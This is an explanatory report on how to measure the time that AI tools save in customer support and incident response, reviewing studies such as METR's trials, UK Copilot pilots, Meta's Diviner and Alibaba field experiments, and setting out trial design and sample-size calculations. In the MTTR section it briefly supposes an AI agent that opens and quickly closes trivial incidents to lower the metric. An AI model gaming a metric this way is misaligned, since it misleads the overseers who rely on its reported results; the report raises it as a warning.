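METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot that gets around the refusals by giving everyone AI. Participants were randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of active time to make one model-training script run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a 1.8-times speed-up. The pilot has no group without AI, so it can't update the 19 percent figure, which describes early-2025 tools. AI very probably speeds such developers up now, but METR has no reliable estimate of how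 much.

The finding about misjudgment may have held up better, although it rests on one trial. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, partly because people use AI for extra tasks that matter less. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2 percent of the people contacted by email responded to the survey.

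### Diaries against observed work

Several UK government departments have tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Excel, Outlook and similar programs. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), from the Department for Business and Trade, compares what staff reported with what observers timed.

The department gave out 1,000 licences for the last three months of 2024 and asked holders to keep a diary for a week. It received 300 usable diaries, a response rate of 32 percent. For each task, staff recorded how long it had taken and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. If someone hadn't used Copilot's output, or had done the task only because Copilot was available, the evaluators counted the time spent as a loss. This sensible correction cut the average saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6 hours, and turned a saving of 1.5 hours on generating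 images into a loss of half an hour.

Evaluators also observed and timed six Copilot users and five non-users doing set tasks. Another analyst scored the results without knowing who had used Copilot. The table converts the diary figures from hours to minutes. The diary row for summaries covers research, whereas the observed task was to summarise a report.

| Task | Diary: minutes saved | Diary after correction | Observed: minutes saved | Accuracy out of 5, with Copilot | Accuracy out of 5, without |
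|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 120 | 36 | −4 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Presentations | 48 | 0 | 8 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Summaries | 96 | 48 | 29 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Emails | 12 | 12 | 0 | 4.3 | 4 |

The observed email took under eight minutes with or without Copilot, so nobody could have saved 12 minutes on it. Real emails may be longer, and with only eleven participants, one slow person could account for any of these gaps. Still, Copilot users finished their presentations eight minutes sooner but somebody would have had to redo their slides, so timing work without checking its quality can mislead. The Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that time savings raised productivity, though it had collected little data on that question.

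Other departments relied more on what staff told them. DWP (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions, surveyed Copilot users and a comparison group in a trial involving 3,549 staff. Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction* reports an estimated saving of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. The comparison group improves the evidence by showing how long people without Copilot say the same tasks take, but both groups are reporting from memory. In the UK government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, which covered several departments, 82 percent of users didn't want to go back to working without Copilot. That is good evidence that people like it, as METR's developers liked Cursor, but it doesn't measure time saved.

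### Why MTTR is a weak yardstick

The usual measure for incidents is mean time to resolve (MTTR), the average elapsed time of incidents over a period. Datadog's *What Is MTTR?* explains that teams start timing at different points, such as when a monitor detects a problem or when a user reports it. They may stop timing when the harm ends or only when they have fixed the cause. MTTR also doesn't measure how many people worked on an incident.

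Even with a fixed definition, a single very long incident can hide an improvement. Suppose ten incidents last 10, 15, 20, 30, 45, 60, 90, 120, 210 and 600 minutes. Their average is 120 minutes, and the longest one accounts for half of the total. Suppose also that the incidents of 15, 30, 60, 120 and 210 minutes happen before a new tool is introduced, and that the tool shortens each of the other five by 10 percent. MTTR still rises from 87 minutes to 138, because the 600-minute incident happens to fall in the second group.

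Davidovič, in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a report that Google published in 2021, used a simulation to find out how often this kind of thing happens:

1. Take a company's record of incident durations.
2. Draw two groups of incidents from it at random.
3. Shorten every incident in one group by 10 percent, as if a new tool had worked perfectly.
4. Calculate MTTR for each group and compare them.
5. Repeat this many times, and count how often the shortened group fails to show a lower MTTR.

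The failure rates usually quoted from the report are 38, 40 and 20 percent for three companies. A manager at either of the first two who relied on MTTR would have had about a 40 percent chance of concluding that a working tool was useless.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and credit a tool with an improvement that is only random variation. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR*, a blog post, simulates twelve months with 25 incidents each, all drawn from the same distribution. MTTR starts below 5 minutes, jumps to about 12, improves steadily for five months and then gets much worse. If a company had introduced an AI agent in the third month, the data would have seemed to show that the agent reduced MTTR.

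John Benninghoff, a reliability engineer, accepts the case against the average but not the advice to stop using durations. In *Measuring Incident Duration* (2025), he replaces the average with the geometric mean, which multiplies n durations together and takes the nth root, so that one very long incident matters less. His simulated incidents resemble those of one company in the Google report, where half last under 70 minutes and 5 percent last more than nine hours. With that spread, the plain average fails to show a 10 percent improvement nearly 40 percent of the time when each group has 50 incidents, and about 25 percent of the time when each has 300. The sizes of Davidovič's groups were roughly within that range, so the quoted failure rates look right.

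Benninghoff also sets a stricter test than Davidovič. The geometric mean must fall, and the fall must be statistically significant, meaning too large to put down to chance. Here is how often the simulation passed:

| True cut in duration | 100 incidents per group | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 9% | 47% | 76% | 96% |
| 25 percent | 38% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
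| 50 percent | 97% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

A company with about 100 incidents a year would need 80 years to collect two groups of 4,000, or 80 such companies could collect them together in one year. A single company could detect a 50 percent cut with a year of incidents in each group. So durations are a workable measure for large effects and for very large operators.

However, the geometric mean doesn't measure total hours saved. Suppose a tool halves the duration of the five shortest of the ten invented incidents and does nothing for the others. The geometric mean falls by 29 percent, but the total duration falls by only 5 percent. Lijo recommends comparing total time for this reason, since managers usually want to know how many hours they saved.

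More data also doesn't correct for changes in what a team counts as an incident. An AI agent that opens an incident for every minor fault and closes it in three minutes will lower MTTR without helping with any incident that people still handle. In *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, de Vesine and Luck (2025) warn about such perverse incentives. Engineer minutes per incident, compared across incidents of the same type and severity, would be a better measure of the saving.

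### Quality beside time

The easiest way to work faster with a model is to stop checking its output. Lijo imagines two analysts who each use a model to draft a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the figures, corrects two of them and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes without checking it. Measured by time alone, the second analyst does better, despite leaving two wrong figures for somebody else to find.

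Operations teams already have four measures that pick up part of this cost, and each has a blind spot.

| Measure | What it counts | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat contacts | People who come back about the same problem within a set period, such as seven days | Someone who emails first and then phones may look like two people |
| Reopened tickets | Tickets that return to the queue after a support worker has closed them | If the software opens a new ticket instead, the count stays low |
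| Escalations | Tickets that go to a more senior or specialised team | A fall may mean that support workers are guessing instead of asking for help |
| Customer ratings | Scores from the people who choose to give one | Ratings may fall because the tool took the easy tickets and left the hard ones |

A company should track all four in the same period as the time saving, and for the same tickets. Suppose the invented desk's drafting tool saves two minutes per ticket, or 400 hours a month, but the share of reopened tickets rises from 5 to 7 percent. Lijo offers a way to weigh the two, the break-even cost of a defect:

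break-even cost = minutes saved per ticket ÷ extra defects per ticket

Here the tool still saves time if each extra reopened ticket takes less than 100 minutes of work (2 ÷ 0.02). At 30 minutes each, the 240 extra reopened tickets take 120 hours, which cuts the saving from 400 hours to 280. The formula leaves out the requester's time and irritation unless somebody adds them.

Reopened tickets reveal only the errors that requesters notice. A person who gets a plausible but wrong instruction about data retention may never complain. To find such errors, someone competent must audit a random sample of closed tickets without knowing which ones involved the tool. By Lijo's calculation, about 300 audited answers without an error are enough to claim, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 1 percent of answers are wrong. If the audit finds even one error, the desk needs a larger sample to make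 the same claim.

Misplaced trust can make a tool look faster because people spend less time checking its output. Lijo had one AI model check briefs written by another, and told the checker that the drafts contained errors one-tenth as often as they really did. Compared with when it was given the true rate, the checker examined seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs rather than none. People may behave differently, but a support worker who has heard that a tool is 99 percent accurate also has a reason to check its answers less carefully.

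### Deflection and resolution

A company that counts every deflected request as a resolved one can overstate its saving several times over. Suppose the invented desk adds a chatbot, and 3,000 requests a month now end without reaching a person. The chatbot solves 1,500 of them, all easy requests that used to take a support worker five minutes each. Another 900 people contact the desk again within a week, and they take three extra minutes each because they have to explain what the chatbot told them. The other 600 give up.

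| Calculation | Hours saved per month |
|---|---|
| All 3,000 deflected requests, at the desk's average of 15 minutes | 750 |
| Only the 1,500 resolved requests, at 15 minutes | 375 |
| The 1,500 resolved requests, at the 5 minutes they really took | 125 |
| After subtracting 3 minutes for each of the 900 repeat contacts | 80 |

The 600 people who gave up also saved the desk some work, but their problems remain. Some of them will now ask a colleague for help, which takes up time that no ticket records. A company can therefore raise its deflection rate without helping more people, just by making the phone number harder to find.

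The software records a closed chat window the same way whether the person was satisfied or angry. Asking "Did this solve your problem?" helps a little, but most people won't answer. It's better to pick 200 deflected requests at random, check whether each person came back through any channel, and contact those who didn't. If half of the 200 have a solution, the desk can estimate that the chatbot resolved between about 1,300 and 1,700 of the 3,000. People who don't reply should count as unknown, because counting them as resolved would repeat the error the check is meant to remove.

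## Comparing work with and without the tool

Careful timing shows how long tickets take with the tool, but not how long the same tickets would have taken without it. A company has to estimate that from other work that people did without the tool. There are about half a dozen ways to do this, ranging roughly from weak to strong, and they differ mostly in who or what decides which tickets get the tool.

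### Before and after

The simplest comparison is between the months before the tool arrived and the months after. Anything else that changed in between, such as new staff learning the job, can look like an effect of the tool. Companies also tend to buy tools after a bad spell, when performance would probably improve anyway (regression to the mean). Suppose the invented desk's average varies by chance between 14 and 16 minutes per ticket, and the manager buys a drafting tool after a 16-minute month. The next month will probably be near 15 minutes even if the tool does nothing, and the company will appear to have saved 200 hours.

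*DrP* (2025) describes a platform at Meta that investigates system failures automatically, mostly by running checks that engineers have programmed rather than by using language models. Meta's engineers compared MTTR at eight teams before and after each adopted the platform, and found that it fell by 7 to 84 percent. They argue that using each team as its own control removes differences in expertise and in the kind of problem. This removes lasting differences between teams, but not the effects of other changes at a team during the same months. The three teams that improved most had averages of 614 to 772 hours before adoption, and some of those averages might well have come down anyway. One percentage also looks wrong, because the paper lists a 56 percent improvement for a team whose average fell from 44.3 hours to 28.4, which is a fall of 36 percent.

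A before-and-after comparison is enough when the effect is large and sudden and the earlier figures were steady. If resetting a password took a support worker about five minutes in each of the twelve months before the tool arrived, and three minutes from the week it arrived, the tool is almost certainly the reason. Attributing a 10 percent change to the tool requires a better study design if the figure normally moves by 7 percent.

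### Users against non-users: the case of Diviner

A company can instead compare tickets from the same months, some handled with the tool and some without. This avoids differences between time periods, but the two groups of tickets may still differ because somebody chose which ones got the tool.

Diviner is Meta's AI agent for finding the causes of failures in the infrastructure behind its recommendation and ranking systems. It searches logs and records of recent changes, tests competing explanations and gives engineers a probable cause or a next step to try. Engineers make the repairs themselves. In *Diviner*, Ghosh, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined several thousand incidents, counting an incident as assisted only if its record showed a call to Diviner. The median time from detection to mitigation was about one third as long for assisted incidents as for the rest.

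A tool that has no effect could produce the same gap. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 incidents, engineers resolve half in 30 minutes by undoing a recent change, and the other half need a data repair that takes 90 minutes. If engineers use the tool more often for the first kind, incidents with the tool will be shorter on average, even though it doesn't speed up either kind.

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
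|---|---|---|
| Undo a change (30 minutes each) | 400 incidents | 100 incidents |
| Repair data (90 minutes each) | 100 incidents | 400 incidents |
| Median time to mitigation | 30 minutes | 90 minutes |

Engineers at Meta could easily have made choices like these. Ghosh and colleagues found that median mitigation time varies more than tenfold across and within types of cause, since shifting traffic is quick while retraining a model is slow. Diviner does relatively well on network and traffic problems, where the evidence tends to appear directly in measurements, and badly on failures caused by experiments. Engineers who have noticed this will call it for the problems it handles well, which may also be quicker to mitigate. Engineers also open the tool when they are at the keyboard and under pressure, while a minor fault that can wait until Monday may get no call and run for 60 hours. Some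 Diviner investigations start automatically from an alert. If those count as calls, the alert rules determine which failures get one, and failures with good alerts are probably easier to diagnose anyway.

The engineers' choices can also make a tool look worse than it is. Very short incidents end before anyone uses the tool, and Ghosh and colleagues note that an experienced engineer may get through a familiar failure faster than Diviner does. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports direct evidence of this kind of selection from a trial at the online retailer Alibaba, which gave 2,895 support workers a tool that suggested replies. In that trial, 17.9 percent of the workers never used the tool, and newer, slower and lower-rated workers used it more. Comparing heavy users with light users would therefore have meant comparing weaker staff with stronger staff.

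Ghosh and colleagues say that differences in adoption, incident mix, staffing or observability (how well engineers can see what a system is doing) may account for some of their results. Their second comparison helps a little. In groups of teams that had written their own diagnostic instructions for Diviner, mitigation time was about 52 percent lower for assisted incidents (95 percent confidence interval 45.7 to 57.9 percent). In groups that hadn't, it was 0 to 10 percent lower. If engineers' choice of when to call the tool explained the whole difference, the reduction should have been similar in both. But a team that writes instructions for its most familiar failures also teaches its engineers when to call the tool, so this selection effect may be stronger in those teams. The confidence interval covers only random error, so a larger sample would narrow it without removing this bias.

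Diviner probably shortens some incidents, since it produces a first useful hypothesis in a median of seven minutes, but the one-third figure is a poor guide to how much. A better measure of staff hours is the estimated engineering effort before mitigation, which was only about 15 percent lower with Diviner.

Since Diviner can start by itself when an alert arrives, Meta could get a much better estimate of the saving by hiding the tool's findings from engineers for a random tenth of low-severity incidents. The comparison would then no longer depend on who called the tool. Without an arrangement like this, comparing users with non-users can help decide where to run a trial, but it does not estimate the saving.

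### Matched groups

Analysts can try to correct the comparison afterwards by matching each ticket handled with the tool to one handled without it that has the same category, severity, time of day and seniority of support worker. In the invented set above, matching on the type of repair would correctly show no saving. If the records listed all 1,000 incidents only as "outage", the false gap would remain.

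An unrecorded factor that influenced the choice to use the tool can look like an effect of the tool. For example, an engineer may call the tool because the error message looks familiar, which no database records. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) covers a second Alibaba trial, in which an AI agent answered customers under a support worker's supervision. The paper matched chats on twelve variables. Some of its comparisons start from chats in which software had detected that the customer was frustrated. The matched chats are similar on the recorded variables, but the frustrated customers may have been harder to please from the first message. If so, the comparison attributes the effect of their mood to the AI agent.

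The analyst can test the matching with very little work by applying it to the month before the tool existed and comparing the people who would later use the tool with those who wouldn't. If the future users were already two minutes faster, the matching has failed. Matching is good enough when the reasons for using the tool are mostly on record, for example when the company switched it on for some ticket categories but not for very similar ones.

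### Difference-in-differences and staggered rollouts

Many companies give a tool to one team before another, which makes it possible to compare changes instead of levels:

effect = (change in the team with the tool) − (change in the team without it)

Suppose Team A gets the tool and its average time per ticket falls from 15 minutes to 13. Team B, without the tool, falls from 16 to 15.2 because a repaired web page helped both teams. The estimated effect of the tool is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 minutes saved per ticket. Team B's slower start doesn't matter. The method assumes that Team A would also have improved by 0.8 minutes without the tool.

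That assumption fails if the company picked its most enthusiastic team, or one with several new beginners about to improve. It also fails if Team A got a new manager along with the tool, or if Team B started copying Team A's better replies. An analyst should plot both teams' results for at least the six months before the rollout. If the lines are parallel, the assumption is plausible, though still unproven for the months after it.

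In a staggered rollout, teams get the tool in waves, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) used this kind of rollout in *Generative AI at Work* to study a reply-suggesting tool among 5,172 support workers at a software company. Teams that already have the tool make a bad comparison, but some common regression methods use them by default. Suppose Team A gets the tool in April and, as people learn to use it, saves two minutes per ticket by May and three by June. Team B gets it in June and saves one minute per ticket that month. Both teams improve by one minute from May to June, so measuring Team B against Team A would suggest that the tool had no effect. Comparing each wave only with teams that don't have the tool yet avoids this error.

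The pace of a rollout is also a design choice. *Optimal Experimental Design for Staggered Rollouts* (2019) works out the best schedule when a company can't take the tool back once people have it. If the effect shows up only in the period of treatment, the share of teams with the tool should rise in equal steps. If the effect carries over into later periods, the steps should be unequal, with a smaller share of teams at the beginning and a larger one at the end. Companies usually run one small pilot and then give everyone the tool at once, which leaves little to compare.

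Difference-in-differences is good enough when there are many teams and the order in which they get the tool is unrelated to their performance, for example because it follows the expiry dates of their software contracts. Choosing the order at random is better still, because it turns the rollout into a randomised trial with little extra work.

### What to randomise

Random assignment means choosing by chance who or what gets the tool, so on average the groups differ only in whether they have it. The company can randomly assign tickets, requesters, support workers or whole teams.

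Randomising tickets gives the most data. In METR's second trial, software developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Operations teams have an advantage here because software can assign each ticket to a group before anyone sees it. Support workers could still avoid or put off tickets without the tool, so an analyst should check that the split of closed tickets between the groups is consistent with chance. Assigning people instead of tasks would reduce this problem, as METR points out, but more people would refuse to take part, and the trial would have less power to detect an effect.

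The natural way to test a chatbot that answers requesters is to compare requesters who have it with requesters who don't. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) reports such a comparison among 44,614 consumers at an online retailer. The consumers without the chatbot got an automatic message saying that no customer service was available, so the comparison shows the chatbot's value against no service at all. To measure how much staff time a chatbot saves, a desk has to send its comparison group to a person.

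### Support workers who learn from the tool

A support worker who sees many well-written suggestions may learn to write similar ones unaided. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found signs of this during software outages, when workers who had been using the tool were still more productive than before they got it. If the tool saves three minutes on tickets that get it, and learning saves one minute on tickets that don't, a trial that randomises tickets will show a saving of only two minutes, because the comparison leaves out the minute saved through learning.

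A tool can also change how people divide their attention. In the trial of Alibaba's AI agent, support workers given the agent finished even the chats it had no part in 1.8 percent faster, apparently because they switched between chats less. Those chats were 94 percent of the total, and a trial that measured only the 6 percent the agent could handle would have missed more than half of the overall gain in speed.

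Randomising people avoids this mixing, as long as the two groups don't teach each other. At Alibaba, most of the people randomised worked from home, which made that less likely. Twenty-seven people in one room will quickly share good replies across the two groups.

In *Multiple Randomization Designs*, Bajari, Burdick and colleagues (2021) propose randomising two populations at once. At a service desk, the software would give a random half of the support workers access to the tool, but only on a random half of their tickets. To measure what these workers have learned from the tool, the desk would compare the tickets they handle without it with tickets handled by workers who have no access. The design needs a large desk, since the learning estimate still compares one group of people with another.

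### The shared queue

Tickets also affect one another because they wait in the same line. Suppose one support worker has ten tickets waiting at nine o'clock and takes 15 minutes on each, or 12 with the tool. A coin flip decides whether the worker uses the tool on each ticket.

| | Average wait | Work | Average elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tickets get the tool | 67.5 min | 15 min | 82.5 min |
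| All tickets get the tool | 54 min | 12 min | 66 min |
| Trial: tickets with the tool | 60.75 min | 12 min | 72.75 min |
| Trial: tickets without it | 60.75 min | 15 min | 75.75 min |

Giving the tool to every ticket would cut average elapsed time by 16.5 minutes. The trial shows a cut of only 3 minutes, because each ticket handled with the tool also shortens the wait for tickets behind it that are handled without it. Statisticians call this interference. Jia, Johari and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentation for Different Scheduling Policies on Queues*, describe the same underestimate for computing tasks that wait for servers. *Markovian Interference in Experiments* (2022) finds in a simple model that the error is about as large as the effect unless the system is nearly idle.

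Interference can also reverse the sign of a measured effect. Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021), in *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, tested a limit on video quality that Netflix had used to relieve crowded networks. In a randomised test, the limited streams had 5 percent lower throughput and 5 percent more delay than the others, although the limit clearly reduced congestion when Netflix applied it to everyone. The other streams probably used the capacity that the limited ones freed.

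A comparison can also overestimate a tool's benefit. In a laboratory test by Spang and colleagues, applications that opened two network connections got twice the throughput of those that opened one, but when all of them opened two, none gained. A tool that moves its own tickets to the front of the queue would look just as good in a trial, but the other tickets would wait longer.

The problem mostly doesn't affect measurements of active time. In the example above, the trial correctly measures 3 minutes of work saved per ticket, so a company that cares about staff hours can randomise tickets and ignore the waits. People may still hurry when the line is long, which would affect both groups.

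To measure elapsed time, the desk has to treat the whole queue at once, which it can do by turning the tool on for everyone on randomly chosen days and off on the others. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) analyses this approach, which avoids interference between tickets but leaves carryover from one period to the next, such as Monday's backlog on Tuesday morning. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) studies a version that discards the data from a set period after each switch. Under its assumptions, halving the error without this step takes at least eight times as many days, compared with four times as many for an ordinary average. Discarding a few hours of data doesn't remove the effect of learning, because staff still know on Tuesday what they learned from the tool on Monday.

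Trials also need enough staff to support the tool. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions* (Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues, 2024) shows that adding participants without adding staff can make a trial less likely to detect an effect, because the participants queue for the same few people. If an AI agent drafts fixes for 40 channels and one engineer has to approve them all, the engineer's backlog can hide any time the agent saves. The paper recommends reporting every result with the service levels that participants actually received.

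### How many tickets a trial needs

The size of a trial depends on how much tickets vary. Suppose that active time at the invented desk averages 15 minutes with a standard deviation of 20, since a few tickets take hours, and that the desk wants to detect a 10 percent saving, or 1.5 minutes. It accepts a 5 percent chance of finding a difference when there is none, and wants an 80 percent chance (the trial's power) of finding a real one. Those two choices give the constants 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

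tickets per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² ÷ (saving)²

= 2 × 7.84 × 400 ÷ 2.25 ≈ 2,800

The two groups together need 5,600 tickets, which the desk receives in about two weeks. Detecting a 5 percent saving instead of 10 percent would take four times as many. A standard deviation of 20 minutes may be too high. In Alibaba's AI agent trial, active time per chat averaged 248 seconds with a standard deviation of 240. With the same ratio, the invented desk would have a standard deviation of about 14.5 minutes and need only 1,500 tickets per group. Any team can calculate its own standard deviation from its records.

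Randomising people is far more expensive. Tickets handled by the same person resemble each other, because some people are faster than others, and the intra-person correlation measures how much. A value of 0.05 sounds small, but here it means that personal averages vary with a standard deviation of about 4.5 minutes. If each person handles 400 tickets, the number of tickets needed rises by this factor:

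1 + (400 − 1) × 0.05 ≈ 21

The trial now needs about 58,500 tickets per group, or 146 people in each. The first Alibaba trial had 5,940 support workers, which was more than enough. The invented desk has 27. A month-long trial that split them into groups of 13 and 14 would reliably detect only a saving of at least about 5 minutes per ticket, a third of the average time. Running the trial for a year would hardly help, because the uncertainty comes from having so few people.

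Records from before the trial help a great deal because they let the desk compare each person's change from the previous month, which removes permanent differences between fast and slow workers from the comparison. The table shows the smallest saving each design would detect with 80 percent power after one month of use.

| Design for the 27-person desk | Smallest detectable saving per ticket |
|---|---|
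| Tool on a random half of tickets | 1.0 minute |
| Tool on or off for the whole desk, by random day | 1.6 minutes, if daily averages vary by 1 minute for other reasons |
| 13 people against 14, using each person's previous month | 1.4 minutes if personal averages are otherwise stable, 2.6 if their monthly changes vary by 2 minutes |
| 13 people against 14, with no earlier data | 5 minutes |

For a desk this size, randomising tickets makes sense. Learning will probably make the measured benefit somewhat too low, but that is better than overstating it. Randomising whole teams isn't practical, because a desk with three teams has a sample of three. Incidents are even harder to study. A team with 100 incidents a year would do better to join a trial with other teams than to draw conclusions from its own MTTR, which is mostly noise at that scale.

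### A lasting holdout group

Most trials end when the company is satisfied. The first Alibaba trial ran for four weeks and the second for 17 days, and each time the company gave the tool to everyone the next day, which left no one to compare with in later months. The desk could keep the comparison going with a holdout group, for example by leaving the tool off indefinitely for a random tenth of its tickets.

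At the invented desk, holding out a tenth of tickets means handling 1,200 a month without the tool. Comparing them with the other 10,800 would detect a saving of about 1.7 minutes per ticket with a month of data, or 1.0 with a quarter. If the tool saves two minutes per ticket, the holdout takes 40 extra staff hours a month, which cost $1,800 at $45 an hour. That is a fair price if the company plans to publish a figure or renew an expensive contract, but probably too much if nobody will act on the answer.

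After a year, everyone handling the 1,200 holdout tickets has used the tool, and some may have lost practice at working without it. The comparison then measures the effect of taking the tool away, which may differ from what the desk gained by adopting it.

### A protocol for one desk

The invented desk could test its drafting tool as follows, with the rules in writing before the first ticket arrives.

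1. **Outcome.** The measure is the average active time per ticket, from system logs, including all further work on the same problem within seven days. Counting that work charges the tool for its own rework. The rules also set a cap, such as four hours, for tickets that somebody left open over lunch. The desk also tracks reopened tickets and runs a blind audit of answers.

2. **Assignment.** The ticket software gives each new ticket a 50 percent chance of getting drafts before anyone opens it. If the requester writes again about the same problem, the follow-up keeps the same assignment. Support workers can ignore a draft but can't request one for a ticket in the other group, and they agree not to paste those tickets into another chatbot.

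3. **Duration.** Everyone practises for one week, which doesn't count. The trial then runs for four weeks and about 12,000 tickets. That is twice what the calculation requires, but it covers the busy days at the end of the month and allows for some novelty to wear off.

4. **Stopping.** The end date is fixed. A manager who tests the difference every week and stops at the first significant result will credit a useless tool with a saving about 13 percent of the time instead of 5. The one reason to stop early is harm. Someone with no stake in the tool checks reopened tickets weekly, and ends the trial if their share is more than two percentage points higher with drafts than without.

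5. **Analysis.** The desk compares all tickets assigned to get drafts with all tickets assigned not to, including those where the support worker ignored the draft. Dropping the ignored drafts would bring back the problem with Diviner, because people choose which drafts to use. To estimate the saving on tickets where they did use one, the desk divides the overall difference by the share of use. If the groups differ by 1.2 minutes and people used 40 percent of drafts, that is 3 minutes per used draft, assuming that an ignored draft costs no time. The desk should use plain averages. Both Alibaba trials analysed the logarithm of chat duration, which suits percentage changes but, like the geometric mean, doesn't add up to hours.

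The result should include its confidence interval. A measured saving of 1.5 minutes per ticket would have a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 2.2 minutes, which is 160 to 440 hours a month for a team handling 12,000 tickets a month.

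## What trials and field studies have measured

Few companies test a tool as strictly as that protocol requires, but economists and vendors have measured several tools in live operations. The evidence is best for customer support because its teams are large and software records every chat.

### A software company's support workers, 2020–21

The most widely quoted figure is a 15 percent rise in issues resolved per hour, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured in a staggered rollout and published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025. The 14 percent figure that Eastwood reported for MIT Sloan comes from an earlier draft of the paper and still circulates.

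The company sells business software to small US firms, and most of its support workers are in the Philippines. Chats average about 40 minutes, much of it spent working out what is wrong. The tool ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT from about two years before ChatGPT. It suggested replies and linked to internal documentation. Its makers had trained it on the company's past chats, with those from top performers marked. Only two people ran the staff training sessions and the company had bought a limited number of licences, so workers on the same team got the tool at different times. During the study, 1,636 of the 5,172 workers got the tool.

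The estimated gain depends heavily on the comparison. Workers with the tool resolved 2.5 chats an hour, 47 percent more than the 1.7 resolved by workers who never got it. But the first group was already faster before getting the tool, at 2.0 an hour. Adjusting for month and location reduces the gain to 24 percent. Comparing each worker with their own earlier record, and allowing for experience gained since, reduces it to 15 percent.

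Managers chose who went to training first, and they could have favoured strong or weak workers. To check whether this affected the estimate, Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the date when a worker's team first got the tool instead of the worker's own date. This gave a larger gain of about 28 percent, so the managers' choices probably didn't inflate the 15 percent. The company had also run a randomised pilot with about 50 workers, but the researchers had no record of who was in its control group, so they compared 22 pilot workers with other colleagues and found similar gains.

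With the tool, the average chat became 8.5 percent shorter and workers handled about 15 percent more chats per hour. The second figure is larger because workers also had more chats open at once, about 1.8 on average, up from about 1.7 (2.4 chats an hour × 43 minutes each ÷ 60). Staff time per chat fell 13 percent, from 25 minutes to just under 22. This is close to the researchers' rough estimate that the company could handle the same work with 12 percent fewer hours. Neither the share of issues resolved nor customer satisfaction changed measurably on average.

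New and less skilled workers gained most. The least skilled fifth resolved 36 percent more issues per hour, while the most skilled fifth resolved no more than before. Top workers also had slightly lower resolution rates and customer satisfaction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tool's recommendations distracted them or tempted them to accept an adequate reply instead of writing a better one. Experience mattered separately from skill, with people in their first month gaining 0.7 resolutions an hour and people with more than a year's experience gaining nothing.

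Time savings also varied with how common the problem was. Chat times fell by about 10 percent for the most common topics, payroll and account access, by 14 percent for moderately rare ones, and by 11 percent for the rarest. The tool helped most with moderately rare problems because workers already knew how to handle common ones, such as password resets, and the tool had few examples of the rarest ones to learn from.

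### Learning, and how long the gain lasted

New workers with the tool reached 2.5 resolutions an hour after two months, while those without it took eight to ten months. Part of this gain could come from workers copying the tool's suggestions, and that part would disappear whenever the tool was unavailable.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at chats during outages, when the tool failed for a few minutes or a few hours. Workers who had used the tool for only a month were hardly faster during an outage than they had been before they got it, but those who had used it for three months were clearly faster. The improvement appeared among workers who had followed the tool's suggestions closely from the start, not among those who had mostly ignored them. The evidence is noisy, because outages are rare and may have happened at unusual hours, but it is hard to explain unless workers had learned something.

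The gain appeared in the first month after a worker got the tool, grew slightly in the second and then held steady until the data ended at about five months, so it was not a novelty effect that fades in weeks. The data don't show what happens after a year, when managers may have raised targets and learning may have levelled off.

The 15 percent figure rests on a subset of the 5,172 workers, because the subcontractors who employed many of them did not record quality consistently. It also may not apply elsewhere, since the study covers one tool at one company with a fairly stable product. Brynjolfsson co-founded Workhelix, a company that measures AI's effects for businesses, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, though not in this particular tool.

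### Five seconds per chat at Alibaba

A larger and stricter test found a much smaller effect. *Generative AI in Action* reports a four-week trial that randomised 5,940 newer support workers at Alibaba in early 2024. Access to the tool shortened chats by 1.1 percent, or about five seconds in a chat of nearly eight minutes. Customer ratings rose by 0.04 points out of five. The share of customers who came back about the same problem within three days stayed at 38 percent.

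Workers used a suggestion in about a fifth of chats. Dividing the measured saving by that share, as the protocol for the invented desk does, gives a saving of about 4 percent for a worker who goes from never using the tool to always using it. This is still well below the 8.5 percent at the software company.

The nature of the work probably explains much of the gap. Alibaba's tool suggested a diagnosis and a next step, and the diagnosis stage took 36 seconds on average. Removing that stage entirely would have shortened chats by less than 8 percent, unless later stages also sped up. Workers already had a searchable library of standard replies, and Alibaba's rules on what they could offer customers, such as refunds, stayed the same. Customers therefore got a quicker and more pleasant conversation with the same outcome.

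A five-second saving adds up at Alibaba, which was receiving about 400,000 such requests a day. At the hypothetical desk, 1.1 percent of active time is about ten seconds per ticket, or 33 hours a month. Even at best, a month-long trial there could reliably detect only savings of a minute or more per ticket, so the manager would correctly report no measurable effect.

Low-rated workers gained most here too. Among the fifth with the worst customer ratings before the trial, access to the tool cut chat time by about 6 percent and raised ratings by an estimated 0.81 points, while ratings in the top fifth fell by an estimated 0.28. Both rating estimates look exaggerated, because the researchers ranked workers by their ratings in the same four weeks that served as the "before" period, when each worker had only about 33 rated chats. Some of the bottom fifth would therefore have improved anyway.

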